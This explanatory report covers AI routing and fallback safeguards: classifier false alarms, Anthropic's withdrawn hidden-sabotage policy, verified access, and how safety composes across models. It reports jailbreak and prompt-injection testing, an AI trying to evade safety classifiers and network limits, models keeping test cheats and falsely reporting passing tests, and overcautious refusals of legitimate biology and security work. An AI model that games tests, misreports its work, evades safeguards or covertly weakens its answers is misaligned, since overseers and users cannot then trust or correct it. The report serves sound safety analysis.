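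The system also missed attacks designed to get past it. In 1,375 hours of work, OpenAI's testers found six methods that worked on all six of their sample requests. The UK AI Security Institute took about ten hours to find a method that got forbidden answers to roughly 78% of a set of requests, with up to 200 attempts at each. When the classifier misses a request, the stronger model receives it, and the only remaining safeguard is that model's own training to refuse.

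At first, OpenAI often applied the switch to whole accounts, so all of a flagged user's requests went to GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says the company planned to check individual requests instead in most cases. When OpenAI published that page, only a test version of Codex's command-line program told users about a switch, and notices in the other versions were still days away. Some programmers therefore used a weaker model for a while without knowing it, unless they checked the logs.

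Anthropic made fallback central to Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5 has the same parameters as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners. Fable 5 differs in having classifiers that detect requests on a few dangerous subjects and pass them to an older Opus model. Later models have similar classifiers. The table combines two Anthropic support pages, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

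| Flagged subject | Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity, such as writing exploits | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Dual-use biology, such as virology or toxicology | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers | No fallback |
| Developing frontier language models | An Opus model answers | Opus 5 answers | No fallback |
| Distillation attempts | May fall back | Blocked outright | Blocked outright |

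Dual-use work can serve good or harmful ends. A distillation attempt here means trying to make Claude write out its internal reasoning, which a competitor could use to train a student model.

The right substitute model depends on the subject. Anthropic considers Opus 5 safe enough for biology questions because it is less capable than Fable at long research projects. But Opus 5 needs its own safeguard against hacking requests, so those go to the even older Opus 4.8.

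The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so a document can cause a fallback even if the user typed nothing suspicious. Claude then shows a notice and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, which may cause another fallback because the flagged text is still in the conversation. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation and they can reword the request.

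### Fallback through the API

Companies that build products on Claude use its API, the interface through which software calls a model. A blocked API request returns a refusal with a reason, unless the developer has set up a fallback to a weaker model. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that the developer has to set up the fallback for every request. A product might handle ordinary messages correctly but return refusals when a customer presses the "retry" button, because different code sends those requests without the fallback. If several agents work on one job, only the agent whose request was blocked moves to the weaker model.

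One answer can also come from two models. If a classifier stops Fable in the middle of an answer, the fallback feature keeps the text already written and the Opus model continues from there. The response records both models, but a developer who logs only the requested model will attribute Opus's part of the answer to Fable.

A false alarm can also cost the customer money. At launch, Anthropic didn't charge for requests that a classifier blocked before the model had written anything. By September it was charging for such blocks in biology, distillation and frontier-model development. Anthropic says charging helps to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. If a classifier wrongly blocks a harmless biology question with a 50,000-token document attached, the customer pays 50 cents for the input on Fable 5.1 and then pays for the Opus answer as well, though Anthropic gives a credit for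 the lost cache. Blocked cybersecurity requests remained free, and Anthropic says its false alarm rates are lowest in the subjects for which it charges.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Even an accurate classifier is usually wrong when it flags something rare. Suppose 100 of every million requests are dangerous, and a classifier catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests.

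| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

The classifier flags 10,094 requests, of which 95 are dangerous. Only about 1 flag in 106 is correct. In general, if *b* is the share of requests that are dangerous, *c* the share of these that the classifier catches and *f* the share of harmless requests it flags, the proportion of correct flags is

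*bc* / [*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*]

Catching all 100 dangerous requests would hardly change this, since 1 flag in 101 would be correct. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% instead would make about 1 flag in 12 correct. For half of all flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 1 harmless request in 10,500.

A second check reduces false alarms, which is one reason OpenAI uses two stages. If another classifier with the same error rates checked the 10,094 flagged requests and made its mistakes independently, it would flag about 90 dangerous requests and 100 harmless ones. Nearly half of the remaining flags would then be correct, but the system would miss five more dangerous requests. In practice, the improvement would be smaller because a harmless request that looks like an attack will often mislead both classifiers.

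OpenAI's precision of 24% to 37% doesn't measure how often its flags are right in daily use. Its test had an unusually high share of dangerous examples, which makes a flag more likely to be correct, but it also lacked the millions of obviously harmless requests that no classifier would flag.

*Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) collects false alarms that programmers complained about. The classifier flagged people who were writing login code, reading network protocols or handling browser cookies, and one who was only tidying up a user interface. Complaints can't show how common such errors are, but most of these are easy to explain, because code that checks passwords shares much of its vocabulary with code that steals them.

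False alarms are a bigger problem in long tasks. At a false alarm rate of 1% per request, a chat of five messages has about a 5% chance of at least one false alarm, while an agent that makes 200 requests has an 87% chance. These figures assume that errors are independent, but in reality they would cluster in certain jobs. If the conversation then stays on the weaker model, one mistake can affect all the remaining work. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions had no fallback, as quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. That may reassure casual users, but an average over all sessions is a poor guide to how often a biologist or a security engineer would see a fallback.

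### The biology block and its repair

Fable 5's safeguards affected biologists most. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the model launched with almost all biology queries blocked. The company had found that the model could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks and feared that it could help someone develop a weapon. But a request alone often doesn't show whether the work is harmful. Researchers who make live vaccines, for example, have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from studying a toxic part of snake venom.

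Anthropic deliberately set the classifier to flag many requests that were almost certainly harmless, as a wide safety margin. It says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. That is a reasonable defence if the alternative was no Fable 5 for anyone, and biologists could still use an Opus model. But biologists bore most of the burden of releasing the model earlier for everyone else.

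The update announced on 7 August reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, according to Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology should now mostly reach Fable. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so Anthropic says Fable isn't yet usable for professional biology research.

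An 85% cut would reduce the false alarms in the example above from 9,999 to about 1,500. This would be a great improvement for users, although only 1 flag in 17 would be correct. Anthropic didn't publish how many dangerous requests the old and new classifiers miss. It says only that the new one still generally catches harmful and dual-use research content, so outsiders can't tell whether the update made the product less safe.

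### Fallback or refusal

Most flagged users are harmless, so how the system handles flagged requests matters a great deal. Suppose a refusal costs a harmless user $1 in lost time and a weaker model's answer costs her 20 cents. In the example, refusing every flagged request would cost harmless users $9,999, while sending those requests to the weaker model would cost them about $2,000. Using the weaker model is then better unless its answers to the 95 dangerous requests do more than about $8,000 more harm than refusals would, or $84 per request.

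A serious cyberattack could do far more harm than that. But if the weaker model is already on sale to everyone, an attacker could have asked it directly, so letting it answer after the stronger model is blocked adds almost no danger. This is a strong argument for fallback, provided the weaker model keeps its usual safeguards. The argument is less convincing when the block comes mid-answer, because the attacker keeps what the stronger model has already written and the weaker model continues from it.

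Anthropic's tests suggest that fallback removes the stronger model's advantage in the subjects it covers. On cybersecurity tasks, Fable 5 with its classifiers performed about as well as Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, which has the same parameters as Fable 5 but no such classifiers, scored far higher on tests such as writing exploits. Anthropic concludes that these safeguards are extremely difficult, but possible, to break.

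How much harmless users benefit from routing depends on the substitute model. Vaughan reports that GPT-5.2 was noticeably worse at coding and stricter about anything related to security, so some people waited longer and were still refused.

OpenAI has since relied less on automatic fallback. According to an OpenAI help page, the company runs extra checks on flagged GPT-5.6 requests and offers the user a faster but less capable model as an alternative to waiting. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that with GPT-6 Astra, ChatGPT and Codex may ask the user to review a flagged action, while the API stops the task. Stopping the task avoids an unnoticed change of model partway through, but a false alarm can end a long-running task unrelated to security.

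The company has also trained Astra itself to refuse more. In one cybersecurity test, Astra refused 91.5% of inappropriate requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Fortune (2026). This training protects against requests that the classifiers miss, but the model may also turn away people who are trying to fix a weakness in their own software. Fortune cites the AI company Hugging Face as an example of an organization affected by such refusals.

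According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, if an organization serves many people through the API without labeling requests by user, one suspicious user may lead OpenAI to temporarily cut off the whole organization's access to its security models. With such labels, OpenAI can restrict only that user.

### The dispute over hidden limits

Fable 5's original system card described a safeguard for requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems used to train them. Under this safeguard, unlike the others, Fable would give a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user, rather than refuse or fall back. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the withdrawn passage, which listed rewriting the user's prompt and adding steering vectors among the methods. A steering vector is a set of numbers that pushes a model's internal activity in a chosen direction.

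Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards. It estimated that the limits would affect 0.03% of traffic.

The policy drew fierce criticism from people who usually disagree about AI. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling it "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, calling it "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected to the restriction itself, because Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else.

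Anthropic reversed the policy within two days and apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation for hiding the safeguard, which was that people can probe a visible one, so it has to be robust before release, while a hidden one can be narrower and produce fewer false alarms. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of restriction.

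The argument about probing has some merit. Suppose a classifier misses 5% of the ways to word a dangerous request. An attacker who sees each block and tries again has a 64% chance of getting through within 20 attempts. If the model always gives some answer, he can't tell when he has got through. But a developer can also counter probing without deceiving anyone, by counting the flags on each account, as OpenAI does.

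Secrecy is worse for people whom the classifier flags by mistake. A researcher who receives a deliberately weakened answer may build on it, publish a wrong result or spend days looking for an error in her own work. She won't know to reword her request, choose another model or report the mistake. Anthropic said that hidden limits caused very few false alarms, but users had no way to notice them, so their complaints couldn't have shown if there were more.

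ChatGPT's distress routing falls somewhere between the two. OpenAI disclosed the practice in general terms, and ChatGPT would name the model if asked, but users would only ask if they suspected a switch. A notice after every switch might embarrass or upset someone already in distress, which could justify telling users less than a coding tool should. Even so, a small label showing which model answered would have addressed much of the criticism.

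### Verified access

A request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" may come from the code's owner or from someone who stole it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) uses this phrase to explain why a classifier can't always tell from the wording alone whether a request is harmful. The program lets security professionals verify their identity and keep using GPT-5.3-Codex for work that might otherwise be routed to GPT-5.2.

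Verifying customers provides information that the text of their requests lacks. If only one request in a million from verified customers were dangerous, the classifier in the example would be right about once in 10,500 flags, so treating these customers like everyone else would make little sense. The classifier probably also has a higher false alarm rate on their requests, because defending a system involves many of the same steps as attacking it.

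By August 2026, OpenAI had two levels of access. Daybreak Blue gives verified defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without the classifiers around it, and Daybreak Red gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive model. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports how often each responded to requests for advanced security work, such as combining several weaknesses into one attack:

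| Version | Requests answered |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | 2% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber through Daybreak Red | 95% |

Removing the classifiers made almost no difference on these requests, because the model's own training already led it to refuse nearly all of them. Daybreak Blue may still prevent many false alarms for defenders doing simpler work, but they need a differently trained model for the most advanced tasks.

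Anthropic has separate programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences, but their coverage is uneven. According to its support page, approved security organizations can use Opus 5 with fewer restrictions, but the newer Opus 5.5 isn't available in the cybersecurity program. These organizations may therefore have to choose between the newer model and the more permissive one.

These programs favor established organizations, since independent researchers and students may find it harder to prove a legitimate purpose. Verification identifies the account holder but can't guarantee what they will do, or that nobody has stolen their password. OpenAI therefore keeps monitoring members of Trusted Access and can remove them. Each of its approvals for Daybreak Blue covers only a particular person or service, project, model and product, so a company approved to use a model in Codex may not be approved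 to use it through the API.

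## What can be promised about a system that routes

With fallbacks and special access programs, several models may answer under one product name, and each model has its own test results. A customer would like a single figure for how often the product complies with harmful requests, but the developer can't calculate it from those results alone.

### From model tests to a system's failure rate

Let *hⱼ* be the share of harmful requests that take path *j*, and *fⱼ* the rate of harmful compliance on that path. The rate for the whole system is

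Σⱼ *hⱼ* × *fⱼ*

In a hypothetical product, a strong model complies with 1% of harmful requests and a weak one with 8%. The router sends 30% of ordinary traffic to the strong model and 70% to the weak one. The product's overall compliance rate depends on how the router splits harmful requests, which may be quite different. If it split them the same way as ordinary traffic, the rate would be 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 8% = 5.9%.

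| Harmful requests sent to the strong model | Harmful compliance of the system |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 1.7% |
| 30%, as in ordinary traffic | 5.9% |
| 10% | 7.3% |
| 0% | 8.0% |

The developer can't easily observe how the router splits harmful requests between models, because these requests are rare and the developer's records don't mark the ones its classifiers missed. Most routers choose by quality and price, so they give the safer model no preference. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that inputs can influence which model a router picks, so users may also shift the split.

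If a promised error rate has to hold for any split of traffic between the models, it can be no lower than the rate on the worst path, which is 8% here. Reducing the strong model's error rate from 1% to 0.1% would not change that promise, while reducing the weak model's from 8% to 4% would halve the promised rate.

Even the 8% figure depends on the weak model failing equally often on whatever the router sends it. Suppose half the test requests were plainly worded and half disguised, and the weak model complied with 2% of the plain ones and 14% of the disguised ones. Its average is 8%, but if the router sends it only disguised requests, that path fails 14% of the time. A more careful promise would be based on the highest failure rate for any combination of path and kind of request.

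A path can also do worse than every model on it. For example, a cascade's quality check might treat refusals as poor answers. If the weak model complies with 8% of harmful requests and the check accepts those answers, the system escalates the other 92% to the strong model. If the strong model complies with 1% of those, the cascade complies with 8.92% of harmful requests overall. Testing the two models separately would not reveal this combined rate.

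Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, therefore propose assessing the deployment policy, meaning the rules that decide which model, documents, checks and human reviewers each request gets. They put a price on failures such as a mistaken refund and subtract it from the system's value. For severe failures, such as disclosing sensitive personal data, they set a limit instead. If *pₖ* is the probability of failure *k* and *εₖ* the limit, every system must satisfy

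*pₖ* ≤ *εₖ*

before anyone compares costs. A saving on model calls then can't compensate for a higher rate of severe failures, as it could if safety were only one more penalty in the router's score.

### Conversations that pass between models

The sum treats every request as the start of a new conversation, but in a long conversation a model may have to continue from text that another model wrote.

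Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, had one model write every turn of a conversation except the last, which a second model wrote. They compared the results with conversations the second model wrote entirely. On a test in which users keep adding instructions, switching models changed the success rate by −8 to +13 percentage points, depending on the pair. Of 72 ordered pairs, 18 showed a statistically significant change, when chance alone would produce about four. These tests measured performance, so they don't show how switching affects refusals.

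Models also pick up each other's habits. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) switched models between the sessions of long shopping, travel and search tasks. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model normally mentioned checking its work more often than a 4-billion-parameter one. After reading the smaller model's history in the shopping tasks, the larger model mentioned checking almost as rarely as the smaller one.

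*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) provides the closest evidence on safety. In its takeover tests, a stronger model takes over a session in which a weaker model has already done something wrong, such as cheating on a coding test or writing a false record. To pass, the stronger model has to check the work, repair it and tell the team. Frontier models passed 81% of these tests, compared with 97% when they started the same tasks themselves.

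Most of the failures were in coding, where frontier models failed 56 of 165 takeovers. In 44 of those 56, the final code still contained the cheat. In one task, the earlier model had added a line that returned a wrong answer so that the program would pass a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 called the test a typo, kept the line and reported that all tests passed, while GPT-6 Astra deleted the line. In a similar task, where the earlier model had edited the test, Opus restored the original and Astra kept the edit.

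All of these sessions contained misconduct, so the 81% doesn't measure how often a switch causes trouble in practice. It does show that good results in a model's own sessions don't carry over to sessions it takes over from another model.

Two components that are safe separately can also be dangerous together. Suppose one model can read customers' payment details and another can send email to any address. Neither can leak the details alone, but the pair can if the second model reads the first one's output. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that this is possible whenever a forbidden result requires two abilities and each component has only one of them. Checking components one by one therefore can't guarantee that the whole system is safe. The proof doesn't establish how often such combinations arise. A developer can prevent the leak in this example by controlling what the two models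 pass to each other.

### Updates that are safe only on their own

A test result describes the router, model roster and settings as they were on the day of the test. In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured what can go wrong when a developer tests later changes separately. They studied the software around a single model (its memory, prompts, skills and tools) and did not test routers. For each pair of updates, they ran the agent with neither update, with each alone and with both. They kept only the pairs for which the agent was safe with neither update and with each alone, and for which each update left the agent useful.

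| Benchmark | Pairs tested | Unsafe together |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 157 | 22 (14.0%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18.2%) |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) |

In one illustration, a prompt update adds Bob to a group of authorized people, and a memory update adds a bank account that the group can use. Each change is harmless on its own, but together they give Bob access to the account. The researchers also found 18 sets of three updates that were unsafe even though every pair within them was safe.

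The rates differ too much between benchmarks to predict what would happen in a given product. Nobody tried to cause these failures, and a router update and a new model could interact in the same way. For example, a new threshold may send harder requests to the small model in the same month that a cheaper small model replaces the one the developer tested.

### How safety rankings hold up on unfamiliar requests

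A developer might hope to prevent harmful answers by routing each request to the model least likely to give one. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) studies how researchers score such routers. Its results show how far a safety ranking from one set of requests can be trusted on another, though it doesn't test formal guarantees.

Their main data are the responses of 44 models to 393 harmful requests in seven categories. A response counted as harmful if either of two AI judges said so. Researchers usually compare a router with the best single model, which they can choose in two ways:

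- **Beforehand:** take the model with the lowest harm rate on the training requests.
- **In hindsight:** take the model with the lowest harm rate on the test requests.

An operator can make only the first choice. The hindsight choice can't do worse on the test requests, so some gap between the two is likely. Bhatti and Vaddina measured how much this gap grows when the requests change. In one version of the test, they split the requests at random, so the training and test requests came from the same categories. In the other, the test requests came from categories absent from the training data.

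With random division, the gap in harm ranged from 0.3 to 3 percentage points, depending on the number of available models. With unfamiliar categories, it ranged from about 4 to 11 points. The next table gives harm rates for the unfamiliar categories.

| Models available | Best model in hindsight | Model chosen beforehand | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 19.5% | 18.1% |
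| 5 | 6.5% | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| 44 | 0.0% | 11.3% | 8.2% |

In each round of testing in the last row, at least one of the 44 models gave no harmful answers. But the models that had looked safest in training gave harmful answers to 11.3% of the new requests, so an operator who promised the best measured result would have been wrong.

On unfamiliar categories, the router was somewhat safer on average than the model chosen beforehand, but typically there was no difference, because in 82% to 91% of the trials it sent every request to that same model. It did much better on familiar categories, beating even the hindsight choice by 1.5 to 3.6 points, because its predictions of harm were far more accurate there. Given one request that a model answers harmfully and one that it doesn't, the predictor ranked the first as riskier about 86% of the time on familiar categories and 65% on unfamiliar ones,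 compared with 50% for guessing.

A second test used AgentDojo, in which hostile instructions are hidden in the material an agent reads. The gap was 0.3 to 0.4 points when the tasks were divided at random and 2.7 to 2.8 points when whole groups of tasks were new. Even a perfect router would have reduced harm by at most two points, because it has to choose a model before the agent reads the hostile text.

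The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Only three of seven safety datasets met the statistical test that Bhatti and Vaddina had set in advance, and the gap between two models stayed below one point on six of the seven. Copyright requests account for much of the large effect in the main data. The 11.3-point gap for 44 models shrinks to 1.2 points when the GPT judge is used alone. The 11 points are therefore not a general estimate of how much safety declines on new requests. But a developer who wants to promise something about new requests should at least test on categories that were not used to choose the models or train the router.

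### What developers and benchmarks report

System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, describe a mix of models and deployed products. For its September 2026 card, Anthropic ran its standard safety evaluations on Mythos 5.1 and separately described the classifiers of Fable 5.1, the version on general sale. Testing without the classifiers shows what could happen if they fail, but it doesn't cover the answers that an older Opus model writes after a fallback.

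Some cards cover more of the whole system. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex gave error rates for the classifiers as well as the model. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Opus 5 gave results for both the finished model and a "helpful-only" version. It also reported that monitoring of the model's internal use had caught occasional attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions. Such monitoring can reveal behavior that tests of the model alone would miss.

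A card can also become outdated without a new model. Anthropic had to rewrite part of the Fable 5 card after replacing its hidden limits with a visible fallback. It also removed a footnote about the alignment of models with the earlier version of the safeguard.

Benchmark publishers have started to label results that combine models. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave 60 points on its index to "Claude Fable 5 (with Opus 4.8 fallback)" and 56 to Opus 4.8 alone. In July, it reported an average cost per task of $2.75 for Fable 5 with fallback and $2.03 for Opus 5 at maximum effort. It later labeled its listing of Claude Opus 5.5 "max with fallback".

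Customers can see from the label that more than one model may have contributed to the score, but they also need to know how often the fallback happened. If one task in ten fell back and Opus averaged 56 on those, Fable must have averaged 60.4 on the others. The overall score would be close to Fable's average, yet a security company whose requests nearly all fall back should expect a score closer to 56. Such customers would learn far more from a fallback rate for each subject than from the label.

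### Models and systems in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, puts separate duties on companies that provide models and companies that provide systems. Under recital 97, a model becomes a system only with further components, such as a user interface. A router and the models it routes to would therefore normally belong to the system, although the Act doesn't mention routers.

Article 55 covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers must evaluate these models, including through adversarial testing, and reduce systemic risks that may come from their development, sale or use. The word "use" arguably extends this duty to how a developer's own product combines its models. Article 53 also requires providers of general-purpose models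 to explain the models' abilities and limits to companies that build on them, with some exceptions for open models.

The Act regulates whole systems most strictly when they are high-risk, as in many uses in hiring or credit scoring. For these systems it requires:

- tests before sale, against measures and thresholds set beforehand (Article 9)
- automatic logs (Article 12)
- a statement of accuracy in the instructions for use (Article 15)
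- a description of how the software components work together (Annex IV)

A high-risk system also needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is an unplanned change that affects compliance with the requirements, or one that changes the system's purpose. A provider could therefore plan certain router updates and include them in the first assessment. The high-risk duties do not apply yet.

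Under the EU AI Act, a support assistant that only explains invoices would normally not be high-risk. Its provider has to make clear that customers are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, but doesn't have to name the model that answered. A small model that the assistant uses may also fall below the Act's threshold for systemic risk. For many ordinary products, then, the Act requires safety tests of the largest models but not of the routed system as a whole.

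### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is a safety classifier that checks every request and answer, whichever model the router picks. In the invented product, suppose it blocks 90% of harmful requests. If its misses are unrelated to the weak model's failures, harmful compliance on the worst path falls from 8% to 0.8%. If it misses all the harmful requests that the weak model would answer, the rate stays at 8%. The developer has to measure this overlap, because it can't be worked out from the classifier's score alone. Since the classifier checks all traffic, any user may also have a harmless request or answer blocked by mistake.

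Added defences can matter more than the choice of model. Bhatti and Vaddina report that, in AgentDojo tests matched for attack type, the strongest defence reduced harm for GPT-4o from 47.7% to 6.8%. They recommend treating each model and its defence as one unit, since a result for the model without the defence may be a poor guide to how it performs with it.

Requiring every model in the roster to meet a minimum standard directly improves what can be promised about the worst path. It also protects against users who influence the router, because every model they could reach meets the standard. However, some cheap models may fail it. In the earlier example of a million requests, sending four fifths to Haiku 5.5 and the rest to Fable 5.1 costs $9,360. If Haiku failed the standard and Sonnet 5.5 replaced it, the cost would rise to $16,200. The standard should also limit over-refusal. Among Bhatti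 and Vaddina's 44 models, the one with the lowest harm rate refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model.

Testing by path means sending harmful requests through the complete system and forcing it to take each path in turn. If a path passes *n* independent tests without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Promising a failure rate below 1% takes 300 tests per path with no failures, or 1,800 for the support assistant's six paths. Even at Fable's price of 4.5 cents per request, the main model calls would cost $81, and paying people 50 cents to grade each answer would add $900. To promise a rate below 0.01%, both costs would be 100 times as high. Finding requests that resemble what real attackers will send is harder than paying for the tests, and running more tests doesn't correct for an unrepresentative sample.

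To keep test results relevant, the developer has to freeze the router, its thresholds and the thinking effort as well as the models. This means giving up improvements and price cuts for a while, and an outside provider may retire a model anyway. Routers that keep learning from users can't offer this stability unless the developer tests each new version before using it.

Logs should record which model wrote each turn, as Khraishi and colleagues recommend. Storing a model's name takes almost no space, and OpenAI and Anthropic already name the responding model after a fallback. With these logs, a developer can trace a bad answer to the path that produced it and estimate how the system actually divides harmful requests among its models, though logging doesn't prevent harm.

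Customers can't easily tell from the answers which model wrote them. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, trained a classifier to recognize models by their writing. It detected Haiku 5.5 in place of Sonnet 5.5 in 87% of cases when Haiku had written the whole conversation, but in only 54% when Haiku took over after four turns by Sonnet, because Haiku had adopted Sonnet's style. Asking the model isn't reliable either, since one DeepSeek model called itself ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations.

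A customer with access to the genuine model can better detect substitution by sending it the same conversation several times and checking whether the suspect reply differs noticeably from the genuine ones. Tian detected 81% of substitutions using four audited turns and 16 extra calls, which cost about $0.45 for Sonnet, with false alarms in 5.6% of sessions without substitution. This is useful for checking a reseller whose logs may be false, but too expensive for every conversation.

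Khraishi and colleagues suggest retesting after changes by replaying old conversations through a new model before it goes live. Nine models make 72 ordered pairs, so testing every switch soon becomes expensive. They found that two numbers per model, one for its influence on its successor and one for its sensitivity to its predecessor, accounted for about 70% of the variation in performance. A developer could use such estimates to decide which pairs to test thoroughly, although nobody has shown that this works for refusals.

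Combinations of updates multiply even faster. If an agent's memory, prompts and tools each have ten stored items, there are 1,300 combinations of items from two or three of these parts, and adding one more item creates another 120. Zhang, Liu and colleagues avoid testing them all by checking risky combinations only when an agent is about to act on them. Their monitor reduced unsafe outcomes among the tested combinations to at most 1.27% while checking 20% to 34% of proposed actions.

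When a product switches models, it can also edit what the new one reads. Choi and colleagues found that summarizing a weak model's history before a strong one took over raised the average task score from 23.7 to 29.9 for one pair. When the weak model took over from the strong one, a summary lowered the score from 28.6 to 14.7, because the weak model had benefited from the full record. The takeover tests suggest that a list of changes helps with only some problems. With the list, an improperly edited test survived in 1 of 18 runs instead of 17, but code written to cheat a test still survived in 16 of 24 runs instead of 22.

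### When several layers are safer than one model

Engineers often build reliable systems from unreliable parts, and a product with several models could in principle be safer than any of them. It depends on how the developer connects them. A router offers alternatives, and a harmful request succeeds if the one model it reaches complies. Layers work in sequence, so a harmful request succeeds only if the classifier misses it *and* the model complies. The system's failure rate then can't exceed the lower of the two:

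P(missed and answered) ≤ min[P(missed), P(answered)]

A layer that can only block will never raise harmful compliance, though it can raise over-refusal. How much it helps depends on whether the layers fail on different requests. Three independent layers that each miss 10% of harmful requests would together miss 0.1%, but three copies of the same model might miss nearly 10%. Chen found that many models get the same mathematics questions wrong, so even models from different companies may not fail independently.

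Routing can also be safer than using any one model if the models are safer on different subjects. Suppose one model complies with 1% of harmful requests about hacking and 6% of those about drugs, and another has the opposite rates. With equal numbers of each kind of request, either model alone would comply with 3.5% overall, while a router that always chose the safer model would reduce this to 1%. But the router has to recognize the subject reliably, and *False Floors* suggests that this advantage may disappear on unfamiliar requests.

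A fallback passes a blocked request to another model, so its safety depends on that model. Bhatti and Vaddina estimated this effect from recorded runs of agents that encountered hostile instructions. In their hypothetical system, a fallback model took over whenever the first model failed to detect the instructions. They estimated that an attack that made the first model detect them less often would reduce harm by 4.9 to 10.6 points, because more tasks would go to the fallback models, one of which was very resistant. Without that resistant model, the same attack would increase harm by 2.3 to 8.9 points. According to the Anthropic support page, Opus 4.8 has its own safety systems and may block a request that falls back to it, which is the right precaution for a fallback.

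Controls outside the models are easier to make promises about. If a payment system rejects refunds above $50, that limit holds on every path, after every router update and whichever model wrote the request. The limit doesn't prevent harmful text, and someone still has to test the payment system. Bhatti and Vaddina recommend such outside enforcement for agents but have not yet tested it. Four policies in their data, including user confirmation and a ban on network access, had no successful attacks in 130 episodes each. However, the records contain no sign that any software enforced the policies, and the models may have declined to follow the hostile instructions.
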